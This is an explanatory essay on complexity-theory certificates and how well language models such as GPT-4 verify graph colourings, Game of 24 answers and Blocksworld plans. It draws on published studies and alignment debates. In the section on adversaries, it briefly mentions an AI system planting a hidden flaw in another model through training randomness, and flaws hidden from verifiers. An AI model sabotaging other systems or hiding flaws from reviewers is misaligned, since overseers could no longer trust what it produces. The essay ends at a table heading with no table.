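# Short certificates in complexity theory and what a trained language model finds easy to check

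## Certificates, verifiers and how a language model checks an answer

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Much of it concerns the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a finished grid is trivial. By contrast, Wei notes, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means doing the addition again.

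Large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text, now produce solutions to many problems like Sudoku, and people often ask the same models to check those solutions, hoping that checking is easier than solving. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) traced this hope to complexity theory and doubted that it applies to language models. They argued that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, the complexity of a task should have little effect on how well the model does it. Judging this argument requires knowing what complexity theory means by an easy check and what a language model does when it checks an answer.

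### Problems, certificates and NP

A yes/no problem, or decision problem, is a question that has a yes or no answer for every input, and each input is called an instance. For example, "Is this whole number composite?" is a yes/no problem, 91 is an instance, and the answer is yes because 91 = 7 × 13. Theorists write L for the set of instances whose answer is yes, so "x is in L" means "the answer for x is yes".

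An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a number k such that, on every input of length n, it stops within nᵏ + k steps (Cook 2022, *The P versus NP Problem*). P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.

NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-instances all have short evidence that a fast procedure can check. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition.) In the form that Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, use, L is in NP exactly when there are a polynomial-time algorithm V and a polynomial q such that, for every instance x,

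x ∈ L ⇔ there is a w with |w| ≤ q(|x|) and V(x, w) = 1.

Here |x| and |w| are the lengths of x and w, and an output of 1 means "accept". The algorithm V is the verifier, and a string w that it accepts is a certificate for x. Without the limit on w's length, a certificate might be too long to read in reasonable time.

For composite numbers, which Cook uses as an example, a certificate is a divisor. Given 91 and 7, the verifier checks that 7 lies strictly between 1 and 91 and that it divides 91. For a no-instance, V must reject every string offered as a certificate, according to the slides of Aalto University's *CS-E4530 Computational Complexity Theory / Lecture 5*. For example, 97 is prime, so V must reject it for every w.

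A candidate is a proposed certificate, which may be right or wrong. Rejecting one candidate does not show that the claim is false. For example, the verifier rejects 5 as a certificate that 91 is composite because 5 does not divide 91, but 91 is still composite.

### Two checks by hand

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. Colouring a graph with k colours means giving each vertex one of the k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. For example, a graph might have five vertices, A to E, and six edges, A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E and A–E, with three colours available. One candidate colouring makes A red, B green, C blue, D red and E green. Another is identical except that D is green.

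| Edge | Candidate with D red | Candidate with D green |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | red, green | red, green |
| A–C | red, blue | red, blue |
| B–C | green, blue | green, blue |
| C–D | blue, red | blue, green |
| D–E | red, green | green, green: reject |
| A–E | red, green: accept | not reached |

Each row requires two look-ups and one comparison, so checking the correct candidate takes 18 small steps. The wrong candidate fails after 15. Five of its six edges are fine, so a checker that skipped D–E would have accepted it.

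*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, gives pseudocode for checking a graph colouring in time proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of edges. The largest graphs in the tests have 28 vertices, so there are at most 378 edges to check, while there are about 23 trillion ways to assign three colours to the vertices.

A program also has to check that the candidate is a valid colouring. The checking code in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) does this because plausible-looking colourings written by a model sometimes leave out a vertex, colour one that does not exist, or give both ends of a single edge the same colour.

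The second example is SAT, short for satisfiability. Its instances are logical formulas over variables that can each be true or false, and the problem is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In the special case called 3-SAT the formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and every clause needs at least one of its alternatives to hold. Cook gives this instance, with four variables and four clauses:

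(P or Q or R) and (not-P or Q or not-R) and (P or not-Q or S) and (not-P or not-R or not-S)

His certificate makes P and Q true and R and S false. Changing P to false, and nothing else, gives a wrong candidate.

| Clause | P, Q true; R, S false | Q true; P, R, S false |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q or R | P holds | Q holds |
| not-P or Q or not-R | Q holds | not-P holds |
| P or not-Q or S | P holds | nothing holds: reject |
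| not-P or not-R or not-S | not-R holds: accept | not reached |

The checker reads each clause from left to right and moves on at the first alternative that holds. It checks six alternatives for the correct candidate and six for the wrong one. No candidate could require more than twelve, since there are four clauses with three alternatives each.

Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding certificates for SAT or for colouring with three colours, or a proof that none exists. Both problems are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would yield one for every problem in NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that the two classes differ at 96%.

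The best known time bound for finding a satisfying assignment fell in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. In the new bound, the exponent grows more slowly than n. This does not place SAT in P, and it may have no practical effect. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer. Checking an assignment still takes one pass through the clauses.

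### Handing the check to a language model

In the looser sense used in discussions of language models, a verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate. It can be a program verifier, which is ordinary code that checks candidates without error, or a learned verifier, which is a trained model. Stechly and colleagues wrote their program verifier for graph colourings as a single Python for-loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each edge in the graph's description.

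A learned verifier receives the whole task as text. *Lyria* (2025), a system that combines a language model with a search program, includes a typical prompt. The prompt describes the model as a graph colouring expert, gives the number of colours, and writes out the graph as a square of letters, where "y" marks two vertices that share an edge and "n" marks two that do not. It then gives the candidate colouring and an instruction to list every error or, if there are none, to answer "No errors". In that format the five-vertex graph above becomes 25 letters. The row for A is n, y, y, n, y, and each edge appears twice.

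Software cuts such a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. To get a longer reply, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again.

The quickest way to get a verdict is to take it from one forward pass, so all the checking has to happen inside that pass. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives the network a question and a proposed answer, asks "Is the proposed answer correct? Yes or No", and takes the probability of "Yes" as the verdict. This worked badly on school mathematics problems, but how well a network checks answers can depend on how one reads out the verdict. The probability that the same networks gave to the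 words of the answer was a better signal, though it still scored only about 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The slower way is to let the model write out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. The verifiers in *Variation in Verification* (2025) take a problem and a response, examine the response in writing, and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". A model that checks a colouring this way can write a separate line for each edge, and every later forward pass has the earlier lines in its input. This takes many more forward passes, and the length of the text is limited. When a verifier in that study reached the limit before giving a usable verdict, the researchers scored it as a coin toss.

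Written reasoning can look just like the for-loop, but the underlying computation is different. The loop's code fixes which edges it visits, so it cannot skip one. It reads each colour from a known place in memory, tests exactly whether the two colours are equal, and derives its verdict from these comparisons by a rule the programmer wrote. In a language model, none of this is fixed in advance. The network has to find the edge in the text, find the colours of its two ends elsewhere in the text, compare them and keep track of which edges remain, all using numerical weights set by training. The verdict is one more predicted token, which will agree with the lines above it if training has made the network behave that way.

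A model with access to a computer can avoid the difficulty by writing the for-loop and running it. The model then supplies a verifier program, which does the checking instead of the network. Shu and colleagues criticize older tests built on graph problems because an agent can now solve them by writing code.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a correct candidate (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). The for-loop makes neither error, but learned verifiers make both, in varying proportions. Stechly and colleagues blamed false rejections in particular for GPT-4's poor results when it checked its own work.

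A verifier's false rejections and false acceptances have different consequences when a model proposes candidates until the verifier accepts one, as in the loop that Stechly and colleagues built. A false rejection discards a correct answer and requires at least one more attempt, while a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two together and is very misleading when most candidates are wrong. For example, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to colour the vertices of the five-vertex graph with three colours, and only 18 of them are correct. A verifier that rejects everything is right 225 times out of 243, an accuracy of 93%. A verifier that accepts all 18 correct colourings and 27 of the 225 wrong ones is more useful, but it is right only 216 times, an accuracy of 89%.

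*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models that judge whether a response breaks a safety rule. In a set of 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it missed more violations. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, which does not shift when one class becomes rarer. By this measure, the first judge scores higher. On the colourings, the verifier that rejects everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, and the other verifier has 94%.

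Balanced accuracy weighs the two kinds of error equally, even when one is more harmful. It also does not measure how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. The better verifier in the colouring example accepts only 12% of wrong candidates, but wrong candidates are so common there that 27 of its 45 acceptances are mistakes. It is safer to report the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, as *Variation in Verification* does, and to state how many of the candidates were correct.

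The two rates show that verdicts go wrong, but not at which step. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) audited 100 solutions from a model that had learned to write out a search step by step, checking whether each line's arithmetic was right and whether its conclusion followed from its own numbers. In the most common kind of line that ruled out a candidate, the arithmetic was always correct, but the conclusion was correct in only 34.9% of cases. In the rest, the model rejected a candidate that was a match according to the figures it had just written.

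The model made the comparisons correctly but failed to draw the right conclusion from them. A for-loop could not fail this way, because its result follows directly from the comparisons. The step counts, 18 for the colouring and at most twelve for the formula, therefore describe how short the check is for some algorithm. They do not establish whether it is easy for this network.

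## What membership in NP says about checking, and what it leaves out

The hope that a language model can check answers it could not find usually rests on an argument from NP. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave a clear version of the argument's first half while explaining OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do safety research that people would then evaluate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, Leike wrote, and if they do, evaluating is formally easier than generating for a large class of problems. He added that experience with SAT, graph problems and the search for proofs points the same way. Leike's evaluators were people with AI assistance. With a language model in their place, the argument runs:

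1. The task has short certificates, so it belongs to NP.
2. Checking a candidate is therefore cheap, while finding a correct one is hard.
3. A language model should therefore check candidates more reliably than it finds them.

Stechly and colleagues rejected the conclusion after watching GPT-4 check its own work. But the argument has gaps at every step that are visible without an experiment.

### Tasks without short certificates

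The definition of NP requires short proofs only for yes answers. A valid 3-colouring proves that a graph can be 3-coloured, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every graph that can't be.

Some graphs that can't be coloured with three colours have a short certificate of this. Four vertices with an edge between every two of them need four colours, so a verifier shown such a group needs only six look-ups. A wheel with five vertices in a ring and a sixth, the hub, joined to each of them contains no such group, but it also needs four colours. The ring needs three because it has an odd number of vertices, and the hub needs a fourth. A verifier could accept wheels as evidence too, but the Grötzsch graph, with 11 vertices, needs four colours and contains neither pattern. No finite list of such patterns covers every graph that needs more than three colours.

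There is a kind of evidence that always works, which is a list of every possible colouring with a bad edge marked in each. For the wheel, the list has 729 entries. Every further vertex triples the number, so the list is not a short certificate. If every graph without a 3-colouring had a short certificate, then so would the no-instances of every other problem in NP, because 3-colouring is NP-complete. Theorists write this possibility as NP = coNP. Few of them believe it, though nobody has ruled it out. (Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions a prover over several rounds, can handle such claims in another way.)

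The claim "this colouring uses the fewest colours" has the same difficulty. It asserts that the colouring is correct, which is easy to check, and that no correct colouring uses fewer colours. For the five-vertex graph in the previous section, the second part is also easy to check, because A, B and C all have edges to one another, so two colours cannot be enough. In general there is no such shortcut. Fortnow's primer in Computational Complexity mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, but the total does not show whether a shorter tour exists. Theorists bring the problem into NP by asking instead, "Is there a tour shorter than 500 kilometres?" This does not help someone who asked a model for the shortest tour and wants to know whether they have it.

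Counting is another case. The five-vertex graph has 18 correct colourings with three colours. A list of 18 different correct colourings proves that there are at least 18, but not that there are no others.

These tasks at least have exact definitions, but much of the work people give to language models does not. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP. One of his examples is choosing the best refrigerator for himself by his own long-term values. He could not write a formula that is true exactly when a given refrigerator is the best. He also could not check a supposed proof, because he does not understand his values well enough to recognize a wrong assumption about them. In another example, a product fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake, and after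 a failure a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was at fault.

A reader objected that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is a problem in the sense of complexity theory. It is probably outside NP, but it can be solved slowly by trying every assignment and keeping a tally. For the refrigerator, no one can describe even a slow computation that would give the answer. The reader was right about the terms, but the objection further weakens the argument from NP. If a task has no exact definition, complexity theory does not place it in NP or outside it, so the argument does not apply to it.

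Software can be easy or hard to check, depending on what is being checked. Wei gives it as an example of easy checking: a team of engineers takes years to write a site like Instagram, but a person can quickly tell whether it works. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on training coding agents, describes checking as the harder problem. Any test only approximates what the user wants, which the user has never fully specified, and training a model to pass the test widens the gap between the two. Wei's check is for whether the site works when someone tries it. No short certificate is known for whether the code does everything its owner would have wanted, and nothing else.

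### Choosing an object and judging one that arrives

Wentworth had earlier given a formal example of a task in which producing something is easier than checking it. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since it can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine whether any given program halts. Wentworth took this to show that the intuition drawn from P and NP depends on how one selects the problems. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

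The halting problem is not in NP because NP limits the length of certificates. A program that halts has a certificate, the step-by-step record of its run, but no computable function of the program's length gives an upper limit on the length of that record.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people get the intuition from everyday life rather than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small part of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He also thought that the halting example depended on borderline cases, and that a pile of sand could have made the same point. It is easy to make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches, but confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough takes very precise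 instruments. The judge can ask for a taller pile, however, and can likewise reject any program that does not obviously halt.

Wentworth answered that the real trouble is adversaries. A verifier has to be right about every input, and an adversary will search for flawed inputs that look fine instead of sending doubtful-looking ones that the verifier would send back. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But he said that a specific claim about a flaw is usually easy to check, so a second AI system could search for flaws and report them. He asked for a case in which such a claim was hard to check. Wentworth replied that a lack of known cases was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano responded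 that in software one can settle the matter by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking C programs that misbehave, and he thought laypeople could see the trick quickly once someone pointed it out.

Both of them are partly right, and thinking in terms of certificates helps show how. A working attack is a certificate that a program has a security hole. The claim that a program has no security hole is like the claim that a graph cannot be 3-coloured, in that a particular case may have a short proof, but no one knows a kind of short proof that covers every case. Christiano's second system can supply working attacks, and each one reveals a hole that can then be fixed. If the system finds none, that is reassuring only to the extent that its search was thorough.

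A graph colouring is much simpler to check. It is wrong if any edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and right if none does. A loop over every edge therefore catches any error, but an adversary can hide one from a learned verifier that sometimes skips an edge.

Leike made a similar concession about adversaries. His example was an AI system that plants a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. Someone reviewing the training code would miss the flaw unless they knew this was possible. He also thought that when reviewers cannot safely run code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it.

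An adversary makes verification harder, but the generator can have an advantage even without one. It can choose an object it understands, as a reader of Wentworth's post observed, while the verifier has to handle whatever it is given. To make a large graph that can be 3-coloured, one can colour the vertices first and then draw edges only between vertices of different colours. This takes no search, however large the graph is. Deciding whether a graph can be 3-coloured, given only the finished graph, is an NP-complete problem. Leike's own exceptions have the same form. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard without the key.

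In both examples the generator had a certificate and kept it from the verifier. The check is easy again if the verifier also receives the colouring or the key. An argument about "generating" and "verifying" can therefore go wrong if it compares a generator that has the certificate with a verifier that does not.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, noted in her reply to Wentworth that P and NP are classes of problems, not classes of proof systems, which are rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. Checking can be harder than generating under a fixed proof system, but not if we can choose the system. Suppose that an algorithm A takes any instance x and either finds a proof that the answer is yes or correctly reports that there is none. We can then define a new proof system in which the proof is empty and the verifier checks x by running A on it. Checking then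 takes no more work than generating. As Kosoy said, this is only the trivial fact that every problem in P is also in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems there is a fast way to check a proof but no fast way to find one.

Her construction answers a different question from Wentworth's, though. Her generator has to handle every instance it is given, while his writes one program of its own choosing. A simpler remedy for his generator is to supply its proof that the program halts along with the program. Any generator that has a proof can do this, but a language model may not have one. If it produced a correct statement because similar text was common in its training data, it had no proof to supply, and the verifier has to start from the statement alone.

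### How hard finding is at ordinary sizes

For problems in NP, the second step of the argument seems safer. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

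Most theorists believe, but have not proved, that finding a certificate can be hard even when checking one is easy. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow wrote that there was not even a viable approach to the question. He suggested starting with something far simpler, such as showing that SAT has no quadratic algorithm, and predicted that this would fail too. A quadratic algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the input's length. So, as far as anyone had proved, finding a satisfying assignment for a formula of 1,000 symbols might take only on the order of a million steps, compared with about a thousand to check one.

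The closest result so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published computer-checked proofs, a few hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Both classes concern quantities such as the permanent of a square table of numbers (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). To compute the permanent from its definition, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all such choices. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rows.

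No one knows whether this helps with P versus NP, and experts disagree about what comes next. In December, Fortnow advised people not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Aaronson wrote in November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

P ≠ NP means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, where instances can be arbitrarily large. Even a proof of it would imply nothing about graphs of a fixed size, such as 14 vertices. There are 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, ways to give such a graph three colours, and it has at most 91 edges, so a program that tries every colouring makes at most about 435 million comparisons, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. For any fixed size, a finite table could in principle list the answer for every graph, so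 a program could look up the answer instead of searching for it. Some tables are small enough to memorize. For example, there are only 288 correctly completed 4×4 Sudoku grids.

The bound on the permanent shows how late rapid growth can begin. For a table with n rows, computing the permanent takes at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c. If c is 1 and logarithms are base 2, this equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). At 256 rows, the bound is n², or 65,536, which is the number of entries in the table. It doesn't reach n³ until the table has about 134 million rows. Although the theorem is among the most important in the field, it rules out almost nothing for tables of ordinary size.

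Results about fast algorithms can mean just as little in practice. Suppose one algorithm finds the shortest route between every two of a network's n points in n³ steps, and a new one takes n to the power 2.9995. The new algorithm is faster in theory, but the saving is a factor of n to the power 0.0005, which is about 1% for a network of a billion points, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. The network would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ points, a number with 603 digits, for the new algorithm to halve the running time.

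Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use. This method tries values for the variables, and when it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Basu and Sabin note that if P turned out to equal NP, the algorithm behind the proof might likewise be too slow to use.

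The statement is also about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for 3-colouring fails on some graphs, but it may succeed on nearly all the graphs that matter in practice. For example, two colours are enough for a graph with no closed loops, and a single pass can colour it even if it has a million vertices. Cryptography therefore needs a stronger assumption, because a code is useless unless the keys that people actually generate are hard to find.

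Outside cryptography, finding solutions has become easier than the theory might suggest. Fortnow's "Optiland" is a world with most of the benefits of P = NP without losing secure codes. He thinks we are close to it and are running out of real problems that would still require P = NP.

Membership in NP guarantees that a certificate can be checked in polynomial time, but not that the check is fast in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet no one could use it even for n = 14. The checks for colouring and SAT are fast, as the previous section showed by counting their steps.

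### From some verifier to a given network

Even if a task is in NP, its check is short, and finding a solution is hard at the sizes in question, a language model may not check solutions well.

The definition of NP requires only that some verifier V exist, and for graph colouring the for-loop is one. A learned verifier N is another procedure, which receives the same graph and candidate as text. The definition puts no condition on N, which may agree with V on every input, agree only on short ones, or answer "Correct" for every input. In all of these cases, the problem is in NP and V is equally fast.

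Hardness is different because it is a claim about every algorithm. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure solves 3-colouring on all graphs. This applies to any language model that reads inputs of unlimited length and replies within a polynomial number of steps. Such a model would therefore fail to find some colourings, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it can check any.

Even the limit on finding solutions may have no effect on a particular set of test problems, because the graphs may be small or easy to colour, or their solutions may have been in the training data. Complexity theory therefore does not rule out a model that is better at finding colourings than at checking them. Such a model might write down correct colourings from memory but make mistakes when it compares the colours at the two ends of an edge.

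The argument's conclusion is also too vague to test as it stands. Someone who colours the five-vertex graph at random is right 18 times in 243, or 7% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a colouring is correct is right half the time. Comparing these two rates directly would make checking look far easier than finding, even though the person tossing the coin hasn't checked anything. A fair test has to compare each rate with what guessing would achieve, or measure whether the verdicts improve the final answers.

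Leike had evidence that was more suitable because it came from observing particular judges. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and he estimated that four reviews take about 12 hours in all. Separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, which Leike considered very high for so little effort. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews contribute less than the 77% figure suggests. The committees could also agree and both be wrong. Still, the figure measures what these reviewers did, which could not be derived from any fact about P and NP. A claim about how well a language model checks colourings likewise needs a measurement made on that model.

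Membership in NP does support the more modest plan of running V as a program on whatever the model outputs. The model then only has to produce a correct colouring once in a reasonable number of attempts, however unreliable it is at checking colourings itself.

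## GPT-4's failure to check graph colourings and plans

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared using a program to check the graph colourings GPT-4 proposed with asking GPT-4 to check them itself. GPT-4 was then one of the strongest models available. A 2024 paper by Stechly and colleagues added an arithmetic puzzle and two planning tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old and its scores are out of date, but they are still informative because a short program can make all of these checks without error, while GPT-4 did some fairly well and failed others almost completely.

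### Five hundred colourings

The test used 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. All of them were planar, which means that one can draw them on paper without any edges crossing. The researchers generated the graphs themselves, so GPT-4's training data probably did not contain them. They worked out the smallest number of colours that each graph needs, and then prepared five colourings of every graph:

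- a correct colouring with the smallest number of colours;
- the correct colouring with one vertex changed to the colour of a neighbour;
- the correct colouring with some vertices of one colour changed to an extra colour, so that every edge is fine but there is one colour too many;
- a random colouring;
- a colouring from GPT-4's own attempts at the problem.

Eighteen of GPT-4's own colourings were correct, so the full set had 118 correct candidates and 382 wrong ones.

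For each candidate colouring, GPT-4 received the graph as a list of sentences such as "Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 7", the smallest number of colours needed, and the colouring itself. If the colouring was correct, GPT-4 had to reply with only a fixed phrase. If not, it had to point out which vertices of the same colour shared an edge.

GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

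A strict verifier can still be useful if most of the few candidates it accepts are correct, but only five of the 30 colourings GPT-4 accepted were correct. It accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones. Picking 30 of the 500 colourings at random would yield about seven correct ones on average. The difference between five and seven is too small to show that GPT-4 did worse than chance, but there is no sign that it did better.

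### Edges that were not in the graph

In its explanations for the 100 correct colourings that the researchers prepared, GPT-4 cited a nonexistent edge in 72 cases and misstated a vertex's colour in 29. Typically, it picked two vertices of the same colour and wrongly claimed that an edge joined them.

In one of the printed transcripts, GPT-4 tries to colour a graph with 14 vertices and 17 edges. Its first colouring had three bad edges (9–11, 10–13 and 11–13). Its critique mentioned 9–11, missed the other two, and added an edge between vertices 0 and 3 that was not in the graph. The second colouring had only one bad edge, 3–11. The critique missed it and listed three other pairs of vertices instead (2 and 3, 7 and 11, 9 and 13). The vertices in each pair had the same colour but were not connected by an edge.

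A claim that two vertices share both an edge and a colour is always false in a correct colouring, but in a random colouring some such claims will be true by luck. In graphs of this size, roughly three pairs of vertices in ten share an edge, so someone who named a same-coloured pair without looking at the edges would be right about 30% of the time. GPT-4's replies contained no invented edge or colour for 66 of the 100 random colourings. A few of these replies may have been acceptances, which mention no edges, but the list of edges probably had some influence on what GPT-4 wrote.

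The inventions also make some of GPT-4's correct verdicts less impressive. The colourings with one colour too many had no bad edges, yet GPT-4 invented an edge for 65 of them. The scoring counts these rejections as correct, although the stated reason was false. GPT-4 noticed the extra colour in only about ten cases. (Reasoning models released later also invented features of colouring problems, according to *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025).)

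### An arithmetic puzzle and a planning task

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. GPT-4 proposed 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. Checking an answer means confirming that it uses the four given numbers and working out its value.

Blocksworld is a standard planning task. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand can move one at a time. A problem gives a starting arrangement and a goal, such as having the orange block on top of the red one. A plan is a list of actions, each allowed only under certain conditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. To check a plan, one goes through the actions in order, making sure that each is allowed at that point and that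 the final arrangement meets the goal.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it on another "overcome", and unstacking it "feast". A block with nothing on top is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". A block "craves" the block directly beneath it. Every plan for one version translates word for word into a plan for the other, and the translation is correct exactly when the original is.

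The table gives GPT-4's results on all four tasks, with the accuracy of a verifier that rejects everything in the last column.

| Task | Correct candidates rejected | Wrong candidates accepted | GPT-4's accuracy | Always reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 87.0% | 74.9% |
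| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Stechly and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, but their error counts give 82.4%, the figure in the table.

GPT-4 was more accurate than a strategy of rejecting every candidate by 12 percentage points in the Game of 24 and by 13 in Blocksworld. In Mystery Blocksworld it was ahead by a single candidate out of 500, and in colouring it was behind. Judged by accuracy alone, the four results look similar, with Mystery Blocksworld ahead of colouring.

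The Game of 24 also shows that a model can calculate poorly and still reach mostly correct verdicts. When GPT-4 had to give an expression's value before judging it, it got the value right for only 49% of random expressions but correctly rejected 95.5% of them. It could miscalculate a wrong expression and still correctly reject it, as long as its result wasn't 24, but it had to get the exact value to recognise a correct one. GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of the correct expressions but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated 24 and still judged the expression wrong.

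### The same problem in other words

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different labels, so a program verifier checks plans in both the same way. GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of correct plans in Blocksworld and 97.1% in Mystery Blocksworld.

The two sets of candidate plans differed because each included 100 of GPT-4's own, and far fewer of these were correct in Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version of Blocksworld. But the researchers also added 100 correct plans to each set. GPT-4 accepted 78 of these in Blocksworld and 3 in Mystery Blocksworld.

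In one exchange, GPT-4 rejected its own plan for the wrong reason. In the starting arrangement, object b craves object c, b is a province, and there is harmony. In ordinary words, block b is on block c, nothing is on b, and the hand is empty, so the hand can take b off c. The plan began with this action. As verifier, GPT-4 rejected the plan because it treated "Province object b" as missing from the starting conditions, although the prompt listed it. The plan did fail, but at its third action, so the scoring for verdicts would count this rejection as correct.

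Even when GPT-4 correctly rejected a plan, it usually failed to identify what was wrong with it. It was asked to name the first action that could not be carried out and the condition that action violated. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected all 100 plans that contained an impossible action but correctly identified the fault in only 24. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 70 and identified the fault in 8.

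A weakness of the experiment is that it changed more than the vocabulary. The Blocksworld prompt gives its rules in everyday sentences and explains what it means for a block to be clear. The Mystery prompt lists facts, such as "Province object, Planet object, Harmony", without saying that the first two must be about the same object. The new words are also misleading, not just uninformative, since "attack" and "feast" have meanings unrelated to the task. The jump from 15.5% to 97.1% therefore combines several effects, and one cannot tell how much each contributed. None of these changes would affect a program that receives the problem in a formal language.

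### Checking inside a loop

The researchers built a loop to improve GPT-4's answers through checking. GPT-4 proposes a solution, then judges it in response to a separate prompt. If it accepts the solution, the loop ends. Otherwise, the critique goes back to GPT-4 with a request to try again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also ran the loop with a program as the verifier. In a further version, they sent GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, without feedback, until the program confirmed that an answer was correct.

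The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in the 2024 experiments.

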